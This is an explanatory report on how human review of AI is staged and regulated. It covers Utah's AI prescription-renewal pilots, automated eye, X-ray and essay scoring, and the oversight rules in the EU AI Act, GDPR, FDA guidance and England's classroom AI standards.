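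| AI's decision | Doctor's view | Cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Renewal was appropriate | 655 |
| Renew | More information needed first | 65 |
| Escalate | Escalation was appropriate | 193 |
| Escalate | Escalation was overcautious | 87 |

Doctors agreed with the AI in about 85% of all cases. The 87 overcautious escalations took extra time but were unlikely to hurt anyone. The state called such caution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

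The 65 renewals that doctors questioned matter more, because without review they would have gone straight to the pharmacy. Escalation could not have caught them, since the AI hadn't recognised them as doubtful. Many may have been harmless, because the doctors wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, without necessarily thinking the medicine was wrong.

Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the cases, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small. The doctors relied on the information the AI had gathered, so if the AI failed to ask about a new medicine, both could miss the same danger. The state has since started an independent review, and Nonalgorithmic reports that ten volunteer clinicians are doing it.

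Doctronic claims 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. The data KUER published include 13 renewals flagged for safety concerns on which both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI. The 97% may be compatible with the earlier 91%, because every request for more information counts as a disagreement in the 91%. If doctors reviewed about 600 renewals and the company counted only serious disputes, the 13 would be about 2%, and 97% agreement would be plausible. But this is a guess that depends on how Doctronic defined agreement. The AI may also have improved since May.

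The absence of adverse events is reassuring about the pilot so far. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* also reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. But a doctor had to approve every renewal, so this record only shows how safe the AI is under review. The renewals that doctors stopped are better evidence of how safe it would be alone.

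It would also help to know how often two doctors agree. An AI that agrees with a doctor on 91% of renewals is doing about as well as a colleague if two doctors agree on 90%, but much worse if they agree on 99%.

### What 250 cases can show

The rule of three, used earlier to check a mental health chatbot, can also test these thresholds. If doctors found no unsafe renewals among 250, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1.2%. If they found none among 1,000, the limit would be about 0.3%. Among 10,000 later renewals, there could still be up to about 120 unsafe ones at the first limit and 30 at the second.

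The table shows how likely reviewers are to come across at least one unsafe renewal.

| True share that is unsafe | Unsafe among 10,000 | Chance of seeing one in 250 | Chance of seeing one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 22% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 2% | 10% |

Phase one would probably reveal a common fault, but reviewers would usually miss one that affected 1 in 1,000 patients. To be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 renewals without a failure. This assumes they recognise every unsafe renewal and that later patients resemble the early ones. People who try a new online service in its first months may be younger or healthier than those who come later.

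The mix of medicines is another problem. The list has about 190, so 250 patients would average little more than one per medicine. A separate threshold for each class would help, but the classes are broad. The metabolic class includes metformin, a common diabetes drug, and levothyroxine, a thyroid drug that requires blood tests for safe use. Reviewers could approve 250 metformin renewals and learn almost nothing about how the AI handles levothyroxine.

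The agreement also doesn't set the score Doctronic must reach to move to the next stage, though it lists what the company must measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI. Officials can decide that a result is too poor, but they will have to do so while the company is pressing for automation. They could resist that pressure more easily if the standard were set in advance.

Utah approved three more health pilots in October 2026, with some changes to the steps. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes one by Nolla Health. The company's AI examines photographs of a patient's face and can prescribe a new treatment, but only from a list of eight topical acne medicines.

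| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI prescribes | Renewals of about 190 medicines | New prescriptions for eight acne medicines |
| Doctors approve before release | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Doctors review everything afterwards | Next 1,000 patients, no deadline | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Doctors review a monthly sample | 5–10% | At least 10% |
| Highest failure rate after a clean first phase | 1.2% | 3% |

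Nolla's first threshold provides weaker evidence, but its mistakes should do less harm. The usual side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and a weekly review can find a mistake before a patient has used a cream for long. It therefore makes sense for the number of cases required to depend on how bad a failure could be as well as how likely it is.

The other two pilots are August AI, which renews prescriptions for stable adults with long-term conditions, and Expect Fitness, which plans pelvic floor therapy. Both need regulators' written approval before they reduce human oversight. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that August AI also screens patients for suicidal thoughts and gaps in their medication.

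### The medical board's objections

Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the Doctronic agreement only after officials had signed it. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. They objected to the lack of consultation and argued that renewing a prescription takes clinical judgement (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). A doctor may need to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the medicine still works.

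Alan Smith, a family doctor who chairs the board, told the Associated Press that when he sees patients after six months, their health or circumstances have often changed. The American College of Physicians makes a similar point and adds that a renewal request can be a chance to notice that someone is getting worse. It opposes letting an AI approve renewals without a doctor reviewing them at the time. Some board members also worried about particular drugs on the list, and the state later removed two.

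The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), refusing to suspend the pilot because a doctor was still reviewing every decision. Officials added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the company had adopted many of their suggestions. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) points out that the letter did not give those experts' overall conclusions.

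This is a reasonable defence of phase one, but it doesn't answer the board's concern about later phases, in which doctors would no longer approve renewals first. The state came closer in May with the Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which argues that doctors often approve ordinary renewals from a queue, with limited attention to the patient's recent tests or changes in health. If so, it is unfair to compare the AI with a careful consultation, because many patients never get one.

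The memorandum concedes that precise national data on these reviews are limited. Its argument also weakens the case for relying on phase one, because doctors who skim ordinary renewals may skim the AI's too. Their approval would then be poor evidence that the AI was ready to work alone.

Doctors also have reason to defend work that only they may do, while Doctronic has reason to play down how hard it is. Perrone reports that a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the program. For Nolla's pilot, the state let the company meet the medical board before approving the agreement, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

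Other critics focus on how the state approves and controls such systems. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, calls the state's approach a flawed playbook, and TechTarget reports that he wants a licensing framework for AI. TechTarget also quotes Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, who warns of "scope creep", in which a company changes a system after approval without the same scrutiny. The sample in phase three might be too small to reveal the effects of such a change. One remedy would be to return a system to phase one after any major update.

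### Who answers for a wrong renewal

A patient whose doctor renews the wrong medicine knows whom to complain about, but responsibility is harder to trace when an AI makes the mistake. A commentary by Jaiswal and colleagues in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, as summarised by Nonalgorithmic, lists those who might be responsible: the developer, the doctor who reviewed earlier cases, the state agency, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms of service.

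The agreement makes Doctronic responsible for running and monitoring the system. It also preserves patients' right to sue the company, at least on paper. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a doctor.

A claim could be difficult in practice. According to Jaiswal and colleagues, Doctronic's terms deny that its service creates a doctor–patient relationship, cap damages and require individual arbitration. The agreement also relieves the company of the usual duty to keep patients' medical records and make them available, although Doctronic must log each step of the AI's decisions. A patient without those logs may struggle to show what she told the AI.

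A renewal can also carry the name of a doctor who never saw it. The agreement protects such doctors from discipline by the state's licensing division as long as they only lend their name to the renewal and have no direct contact with the patient. This is fair to a doctor who had no say in the decision, but a patient who sees the doctor's name on the label may think someone has accepted professional responsibility for her treatment, something people in the Singapore experiment valued highly.

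The doctor who first prescribed the medicine has little say either. Zach Boyd, who runs the state's AI office, told the medical board that doctors could not opt out because patients deal directly with Doctronic. A doctor who planned to check a patient's kidneys at the next renewal may find that the patient no longer needs an appointment to renew.

### When review keeps people from treatment

The best argument for reducing review is that patients may otherwise go without medicine. According to the company's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least part of the county. In MS NOW's *Letting AI process refills is the wrong solution to a pressing problem*, an emergency doctor describes a woman in her 60s who had run out of blood pressure medicine days earlier. She couldn't see her doctor for weeks or get a renewal by phone, so she waited four hours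 in an emergency department for a drug she had taken successfully for five years.

That doctor still opposes the pilot, arguing that automation means giving up on the relationship between patient and doctor. Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) takes the opposite view and presents doctors' resistance as an obstacle to affordable care. For the woman in the emergency department, an AI renewal that week would not have replaced a careful consultation.

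A simple comparison shows what has to be true for the access argument to succeed. Let *u* be the share of renewals that are unsafe and that review would stop, and *H* the average harm each would do. Let *g* be the share of patients who go without medicine because of review, and *L* the average harm of that gap. Removing review reduces total harm if:

*gL* > *uH*

Suppose review stops an unsafe renewal for 1% of patients but causes 5% to miss some medicine. Removing review would be better unless an unsafe renewal did more than five times as much harm as a gap in treatment. The answer could differ between drugs, which is another reason to withdraw review from one group of medicines at a time. A gap in contraception can lead to pregnancy, while renewing a heart drug without a blood test could be dangerous.

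However, *g* may be small, because a doctor can review a renewal without a local appointment. Doctronic's doctors work online, so a patient in a county without a doctor can get a renewal in phase one too. Before the pilot, the company had more than 100 doctors in Utah and offered video visits for $39. Much of the improvement in access comes from moving renewals online, which is possible even when a doctor approves each one.

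At its present size, the pilot would not strain its reviewers. If each review took two minutes, 2,317 requests would take about 77 hours spread over nine months. At a million renewals a year, review would take more than 33,000 hours, the work of about 19 full-time doctors. Cost could become a problem before workload does. If a doctor's time cost $150 an hour, a two-minute review would cost $5, more than the $4 Doctronic charges for the whole renewal.

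Doctors would also still be involved without review, because at the five-month rate the AI would pass more than a quarter of cases to them. The company could reduce that share by making the AI less cautious, but the AI would then handle alone some cases that doctors now think need their attention.

The state's office acknowledged early in the pilot that it had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. For example, it plans to measure the time from request to pharmacy in phase three, but it could also do so in phase one. If patients already got their medicine within an hour, removing the doctor would have much less benefit.

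### Eye scans and chest X-rays

Diabetic eye screening became autonomous by another route. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy. Without a specialist's involvement, it either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another screening in a year.

Before release, the company tested the software in a trial with 900 patients at primary care clinics. The software detected about 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the rest. The researchers compared its results with those of an independent reading centre that had more detailed images, so they could detect mistakes that a doctor who saw only the software's photographs might have missed. Utah's reviewers, by contrast, relied on what the AI had gathered.

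Before release, a trial like this can show how often a system misses disease. Utah's phases can show problems that appear only in ordinary use, such as patients who misunderstand a question. A clinic could start with an independent trial and then reduce review in stages.

The 87% figure also means that about one in eight patients with the disease would get a false all-clear. That may still be acceptable, because many people with diabetes miss their yearly eye examination and the software can find disease in some of them. The judgement would be different if patients who could easily see a specialist used the software instead.

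ChestLink, software made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report on some chest X-rays without a radiologist. It reports alone only on images it classifies as normal with high confidence. This saves radiologists time on healthy patients, and they still read every other image.

The main danger in this arrangement is that the software confidently misses a disease and so never escalates the case. A hospital could look for such misses by having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the software had cleared, though a small sample would probably not include rare misses.

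### Exams and AI tutors

Utah had already reduced human review of its school exams in a similar way. State officials told NPR in 2018 that people had at first read every essay scored by software, but that software alone now scored most of them. It passed about a fifth to human scorers, for example because an essay was unusual or fell between two marks. By 2024, Texas also used software to score most written answers on its state tests, and people scored about a quarter.

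Exams are well suited to the gradual withdrawal of human review. Thousands of pupils answer the same question, so human scorers can mark many answers before the software marks any alone. A state can also check whether the software agrees with a human scorer as often as two human scorers agree with each other. Results usually come out weeks after the exam, which leaves time to correct mistakes before they affect anyone. A wrong mark can still do harm, and the parents and pupils in the English workshops rejected AI marking for exams.

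Mistakes can also get past the people who check. In 2025, Massachusetts found that AI had given wrong scores to about 1,400 essays on its state tests. The errors were discovered after a teacher reread her pupils' essays and noticed that the scores looked wrong. She knew the children's work and could see both the essays and the scores, which many parents and pupils can't.

AI tutors usually start without anyone approving each reply, as the statistics assistant at Saarland University did. The LearnLM trial, in which human tutors approved every message, was an exception. In Utah's terms, most AI tutors begin in phase three, sometimes without anyone regularly reading a sample of their replies.

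One reason is that a company needs legal permission to prescribe a drug but not to explain fractions. Doctronic had to ask Utah to waive its rules, so officials could demand phases and monthly reports. A school can often start using an AI tutor without a regulator's approval, and pupils can use a general chatbot at home without asking the school.

A patient can wait an hour for a renewal, but a pupil stuck on an equation wants help before the lesson moves on. If a teacher had to approve every reply to a class of 30, many pupils would stop using the tutor or find one that answered immediately.

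Schools may also expect less harm from mistakes. A teacher can correct a bad explanation next week, but by then a dangerous drug may already have made someone ill. That is a good reason to accept lighter oversight of a maths tutor's explanations, but a bad reply to a pupil who mentions self-harm could be as serious as a wrong prescription.

Harm is also harder to notice in schools. If a patient gets a rash or collapses, a doctor may be able to trace it to a medicine. A pupil who learns a wrong method may just get lower marks months later, which could have many causes. A lack of reported harm is therefore weaker evidence that an AI tutor works well than that a drug does, especially if no one regularly reads the tutor's replies.

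A school copying Utah's phases would have to decide what counts as a case. In the LearnLM trial, tutors reviewed 3,617 drafts for only 165 pupils. They could have stopped approving drafts early in the trial if the limit had been 250 messages, but would still have been approving them at the end if it had been 250 pupils. Messages to the same pupil are often alike, so thousands of drafts from a few classes may give little idea of how an AI tutor handles a child who reads poorly or is learning in a second language.

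## What laws and official standards require

Utah could require doctors to approve Doctronic's first prescription renewals because the company needed the state to waive its prescribing rules. Few laws specify so precisely who must check what. The European Union's AI Act requires that a qualified person be able to overrule certain AI systems, but it doesn't require anyone to review every output. In the United States, giving doctors the means to check software can exempt it from medical-device regulation. England's standards for classroom AI mostly call for limits on what the software writes and for alerts to staff about what pupils write.

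### Article 14, clause by clause

The AI Act, passed in 2024, applies its main oversight duties to systems it classifies as high-risk. It divides these duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The company that sells the skin program is a provider, and the clinic that buys it is a deployer.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that a provider could reasonably foresee. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer to put in place, or do both. The safeguards must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

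Article 14 then lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples in the table don't come from the Act.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Dermatologist with the skin program | Teacher with an essay grader |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Know that it does badly on blurred photographs | Know that its maker tested it only on older pupils' essays |
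| Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a "benign" result can make a mole look harmless | Remember that the AI's mark can influence her own |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know what a risk score of 0.2 means | Know whether a low mark reflects the argument or the spelling |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Order a biopsy despite a "benign" result | Replace the mark |
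| Intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop | Halt automatic results after a faulty update | Stop the marks from going out |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve an AI system's output before it is used. A clinic could let a skin-diagnosis program send results to patients while a dermatologist monitors it and can stop it, provided that this is proportionate to the risk. Patients who expect a doctor to have the final say on a diagnosis therefore can't rely on Article 14 to guarantee it. The article does require approval for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two qualified people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

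The clause on automation bias is also modest, requiring only that overseers can stay aware of the problem. A provider might try to comply by putting a warning in the manual. Awareness may not be enough, since wrong advice impaired reasoning even among doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI.

### What the clinic or school must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers, such as clinics and schools. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and give them the support they need. It must also monitor how the system operates. If it has reason to think that the system poses a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities.

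Article 26 does not mention time. A court might decide that "support" includes enough time to do the job, but the deployer is otherwise free to organise its own staff. A school could give a well-trained teacher full authority to change marks but only 15 seconds to review each essay.

Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other laws, such as data-protection rules, say otherwise. A clinic can use the logs to investigate a mistake discovered later. Keeping them also limits how far the clinic can satisfy patients who want their records deleted immediately, although a log need not contain everything a patient typed.

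Deployers must tell people when they use AI to make, or help make, decisions about them, if the use is listed in Annex III of the Act. That list includes grading, so a school would have to tell pupils about an AI that helps grade them. The duty doesn't cover the skin program if it is high-risk only because it is a medical device, so a patient would have to rely on other laws or on the clinic choosing to tell them.

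### Which educational uses are high-risk

Limante (2026), in *AI in Education*, lists the four educational uses in Annex III: deciding on admission, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* explains that such systems can shape a person's education and career, and so their ability to earn a living. It also gives examples of systems that are and aren't covered.

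| Use of AI | High-risk? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Grading work that counts towards a final mark | Yes | It affects the pupil's evaluation |
| A learning assistant whose reports help teachers decide grades | Yes | It also affects the pupil's evaluation |
| Placing pupils in beginner or advanced classes | Yes | It affects the level of education they receive |
| Watching for cheating during an exam | Yes | It monitors behaviour in a test |
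| A language app that a pupil chooses to use | No | No school requires it, and it leads to no qualification |
| A companion that adapts lessons for pupils with dyslexia or autism | No | Its purpose is not to grade or assess them |
| Checking homework for plagiarism | No | The pupil did the work outside a supervised test |
| Watching for bullying in corridors | Usually not | It has nothing to do with a test |
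| Averaging a pupil's marks for the year | Exempt | It is a narrow procedural task |

The Commission classifies educational AI as high-risk mainly based on whether it affects a pupil's marks or opportunities. This fits the concerns of the parents and pupils in England, who worried most about AI in exams. But they also wanted teachers to monitor AI tutors, and a tutor that doesn't affect grades can fall outside the high-risk rules even if it regularly talks to a distressed child.

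The Commission's examples also seem hard to reconcile with the text of the Act. Annex III covers AI that evaluates learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process". An AI tutor that tests a pupil on fractions and uses the score to choose the next exercise seems to do this. Yet the Commission places the companion that builds personalised learning pathways outside the category, on the grounds that it doesn't assess learning. A court might not accept that distinction for a tutor that constantly measures what its pupils know.

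In another example, a human supervisor suspects a student of cheating in an online test and asks an AI to confirm or deny the suspicion. The Commission exempts this system because it only improves the result of a human activity already completed. But a supervisor who already suspects the student may be especially ready to accept an AI report that confirms the suspicion.

If an AI system that watches for cheating is high-risk, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires people to oversee it, but does not stop the school from monitoring students. A school could appoint capable overseers and still record every student's face and keystrokes throughout an exam.

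### Medical devices and the later dates

The Act covers medical AI mainly through device law. Software is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and if device law requires an outside body to assess it. These conditions cover most diagnostic software, including the skin program. An AI that only books appointments is not a medical device.

None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for educational uses and a year later for medical devices. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), because the technical standards that would help companies comply were late. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for educational uses and 2 August 2028 for medical devices. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, lawmakers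 fast-tracked the change to take effect before the original August deadline.

If a company puts an essay grader on the market before December 2027, the rules will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. But systems intended for public authorities, which probably include many made for state schools, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A private school could in principle keep using an unchanged grader indefinitely, though companies update AI products so often that few are likely to stay unchanged.

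The amendment also softened a general duty to train staff. Organisations that use any AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, but now they only have to take steps to support their learning. The stricter requirement that overseers be competent still applies to high-risk systems.

The rules for devices could change again. The amendment lets the Commission limit duties under the AI Act where device law already gives equal protection. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a separate proposal from December 2025 that would make device law the primary framework for medical AI. The effect on oversight would depend on whether device law then contained requirements as explicit as those listed in Article 14.

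### Decisions by machine alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, already restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Refusing someone a university place would probably count.

Baum and Laux argue that this wording provides weaker protection than Article 14, because it depends on whether a person took part in the decision, not on whether they did so effectively. A university could have an employee click "confirm" under each rejection and claim that the decision was not solely automated. Under Article 14, the employee would also have to be able to understand, monitor and overrule the system.

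Live monitoring could create the opposite problem. Suppose the AI rejects applicants by default while an attentive admissions officer watches and can step in. This might satisfy Article 14, but if she didn't intervene in an applicant's case, the applicant could say that a machine alone had decided it. A university might therefore need someone who takes part in every rejection and is well prepared to correct the AI.

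Having a human involved in name only may not be enough under Article 22 either. Baum and Laux note that in *SCHUFA*, a case about credit scores, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision. By analogy, if teachers adopt nearly every mark an AI proposes, the proposed mark may itself count as an automated decision. The ruling doesn't settle how Article 22 applies to schools.

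Article 22 has exceptions, such as when a person gives explicit consent. Even then, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

### When a doctor's review keeps software unregulated

In the United States, a doctor's ability to check an AI helps determine whether the FDA regulates it. Under a 2016 law, some software that supports clinical decisions does not count as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions such software must meet to be exempt. It must not analyse medical images, or signals such as an electrocardiogram. It must work with medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional rather than a patient. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

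The skin program fails the first condition because the FDA counts dermatological photographs as medical images. The program is still a device even if a dermatologist examines every mole. Software that reads a patient's records and suggests a treatment to her doctor could meet all four conditions, but it would fail the third if it sent the same suggestion to the patient.

The FDA relaxed its approach in January 2026. According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), the 2022 guidance ruled out software that gave a single answer instead of a list of options. The new version still excludes a "specific" diagnostic or treatment output, which FDA Law Blog finds a bit confusing. But National Law Review (2026) reports that the FDA will ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a professional. This makes such software easier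 to sell, but it may also make review harder, because a doctor who sees one answer instead of a list may agree without comparing options.

National Law Review notes that, to meet the condition about independent review, the software should give a doctor relevant information about the patient, including what is known and unknown, so that she can apply her own judgement. The company doesn't have to show that doctors read this information. European law requires effective oversight of high-risk software, whereas American law can leave software outside device regulation if it is easy to check. Both sets of rules concern whether the doctor can review the output much more than whether she does.

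State laws can be stricter. Illinois and Nevada ban AI therapy even when a licensed therapist watches the conversation.

### England's standards for classroom AI

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) lists what the department expects of AI products for schools and colleges in England. It is written mainly for the companies that make and supply these products. SWGfL, an online-safety charity, described the 2025 version as non-statutory, meaning it doesn't itself create legal duties. Schools can still use the standards to decide what to buy, and some expectations overlap with binding laws on data protection and online safety.

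Throughout a conversation, filtering must prevent pupils from generating or seeing harmful material. It should account for the pupil's age and needs, and cover images, other languages and common misspellings. Monitoring includes recording what pupils type and what the AI replies. If a pupil looks for harmful content or discloses something that suggests a risk to their safety, the product should alert staff. The school must enter contact details for its safeguarding lead (the person responsible for child protection), and the supplier must confirm them before activating the product.

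Some expectations oversee the AI, some monitor the pupil, and several do both.

| What the department expects | Overseeing the AI | Monitoring the pupil |
|---|---|---|
| Filter harmful content | Yes, by limiting what it can write | Partly, by checking what pupils ask for |
| Test new versions before release | Yes | No |
| Give a full solution only after a genuine attempt | Yes, through advance limits | Partly, by checking whether the pupil tried |
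| Record prompts and replies | Yes, if someone reads the replies | Yes |
| Alert staff to signs of danger | No | Yes |
| Report how often pupils get the AI to do their thinking | Yes, by showing how much it gives away | Yes |
| Report how long each pupil uses it | No | Yes |

The monitoring expectations are mainly about pupils. They do not include having a teacher regularly read ordinary chats to check whether the AI explains fractions correctly. The logs would make such a review possible, and suppliers should test that their products work as intended, but a bad explanation could still go unnoticed at the school. The parents and pupils in the English workshops expected more than this.

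The department makes some effort to protect pupils' privacy. Under its standards, teachers should learn how personal or emotional a pupil's exchanges are without seeing their content, and products should avoid drawing pupils into conversations about sensitive subjects. The standards also refer to an official code that says children should be clearly told if someone is tracking them. Even so, a teacher may learn that a pupil has become emotionally involved with a chatbot, which is personal information.

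High-risk alerts must reach the responsible person within an "agreed timescale", but the department doesn't specify how long that is. A school and supplier could agree on five minutes or the next working day. If they choose the next working day, a pupil who writes about self-harm at 11 p.m. may wait overnight or longer for a response, even if the software detects the message correctly.

### Who must show that oversight works

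An AI company in Europe must put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment before selling it, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. This assessment checks that the product meets the Act's requirements, including Article 14. For medical devices, an outside body normally takes part. The 2026 amendment's list of the kinds of AI that outside assessors can apply to check does not include education, so the maker of an essay grader will generally assess its own product.

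Assessors can easily confirm that a stop button works or that the manual explains a risk score. Confirming in advance that teachers will notice when the AI gives a wrong mark is much harder, because this also depends on their workload and on how often the AI makes mistakes at their school. Article 26 of the EU AI Act doesn't require the school to find out afterwards how many errors its teachers catch.

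| Rule | Oversight required | Who must provide for it | What they must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | A competent person who can monitor, override and stop the system | Provider and deployer | The provider must show that the design complies; the deployer need not test its reviewers |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human involvement in significant decisions, with exceptions | The organisation that decides | That the decision was not solely automated, or that an exception applies |
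| FDA's exclusion for decision support | A professional who can review the basis for a recommendation | The software company | That the software is meant to allow this review, not that doctors carry it out |
| Department for Education's standards | Filters, logs and alerts to staff | Mainly the supplier | "Sufficient evidence" that the product meets the standards |

The English standards don't specify how much evidence is enough. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* invites imagined examples of educational AI, because the university and the department are still working out what the standards mean in practice.

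Critics object that such rules assume people can do what the law requires. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the EU relies on oversight to reduce risk without any evidence that it works. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, one speaker warns that people don't always judge AI decisions well, partly because it isn't always clear how a model reached its result. Baum and Laux cite research by Green and Chen in which people formally made the decisions, but seeing an algorithm's risk assessments changed those decisions and sometimes made them less accurate or less fair.

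Some evidence favours oversight, since the doctors who reviewed AMIE's work corrected some of its mistakes, but they also introduced new ones. This supports a limited criticism of lawmakers, who assume that companies can design effective oversight and schools can assign it, although whether it works varies with the task and the reviewer. If oversight fails, the law may also make a dangerous product look safe and leave the overseer to take the blame.

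Legislators could require evidence from actual use, such as how many planted errors a clinic's doctors catch. This would take time, and regulators would still have to decide what result was good enough.

### Someone to appeal to

Oversight can give people somewhere to take a complaint, even if reviewers miss many errors. A pupil who thinks an AI has marked her essay unfairly needs someone with the authority to read it again. The teacher then doesn't have to spot the mistake among hundreds of correct marks, because the pupil has already pointed it out.

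The earlier arithmetic for prior approval shows how much this can help. Suppose an AI marks 1,000 essays and gets ten wrong. A teacher who corrects 60% of wrong marks but spoils 1% of right ones would leave about 14 errors if she reviewed every essay. If she reviewed only 20 essays whose marks students had appealed, five of them wrongly marked, she would correct about three and probably spoil none, leaving about seven errors. These figures are invented, but they show why a reviewer can do more good by checking a few doubtful cases than by checking many mostly correct ones.

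Appeals catch only mistakes that people notice and want to change. A pupil is unlikely to complain that her mark is too high, and a patient whom the skin program wrongly reassures has no reason to complain until the melanoma grows. Pupils whose parents know how to challenge a school may also appeal more often, so appeals could correct errors unevenly.

People also need to know that there is an AI decision to appeal. The AI Act's duty to tell pupils about AI grading would help, as would the formal complaints process that England's Department for Education expects suppliers to have. But a complaint to a supplier may fix the product without changing the pupil's mark, so the pupil still needs a teacher who can see the essay and overrule the AI.

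## Designing oversight around what people expect

The law leaves most details of oversight to clinics and schools, but people's expectations limit which designs will work. Patients may avoid a service if nobody seems to be in charge, and teachers may ignore software they can't correct. Expectations also affect what people type, since a pupil who thinks her teacher reads the chats may hide what she doesn't understand. People also rely on the checking they assume is happening, so a patient who believes a nurse reads every message may report chest pain to a chatbot and wait for a call.

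### Three mismatches

What people believe about oversight can differ from what they get in three ways.

| Mismatch | Example | Likely harm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less oversight than users believe | Patients think a nurse reads every message, but staff read a weekly sample | They trust unchecked advice or wait for help that isn't coming | Add the oversight or correct the belief |
| More oversight than users know of | A pupil confides in an AI tutor, unaware that software passes some chats to a teacher | The pupil loses privacy without agreeing to it and may stop trusting the school | Tell users or read less |
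| Oversight that is present but ineffective | A doctor approves every reply but has ten seconds for each | Mistakes reach patients with a doctor's name on them | Give the doctor more time, information or authority, and test whether she catches errors |

One system can have several of these problems. An AI homework tutor might scan every chat for signs of self-harm while nobody checks its explanations. Parents would then think the school oversees the AI more closely than it does, and pupils would not realize how closely the system monitors their chats.

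An accurate notice about oversight can correct a false belief, but it can't make weak oversight effective. The statement "A doctor approved this reply" is true even if the doctor barely looked at it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn of an "illusion of human control", in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked people to judge defendants with support from what they believed was an AI. Incorrect support affected their judgements, even though the decision was theirs. In the University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*, Nicholson Price, a law professor who worked on the rash experiment, warns health systems not to assume that clinicians will be available to oversee AI at each visit,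 or will have the time, training or skill to do so.

### How much control people want

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid an algorithm after learning that it makes mistakes, even if it makes fewer than people do. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people would accept an imperfect algorithm if they could change its answers. In their first study, 288 people used nine facts about each of 20 American pupils to predict how the pupils had ranked on a maths test. The researchers paid them more for accurate predictions and told them that a statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of the participants who had to choose between the model's unchanged predictions and their own, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each of its predictions by up to 10 percentiles.

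A second study, with 816 people, varied how far participants could adjust the model.

| Largest adjustment, in percentiles | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 | 68% |
| 5 | 71% |
| 10 | 71% |

People wanted some control, but the amount hardly mattered. In a third study, having control in the first round also made people more willing to give it up in the second. Of those who had been able to adjust the model, 30% then chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to accept its predictions. People also chose another person's predictions more often when they could adjust them, so the preference wasn't specific to machines.

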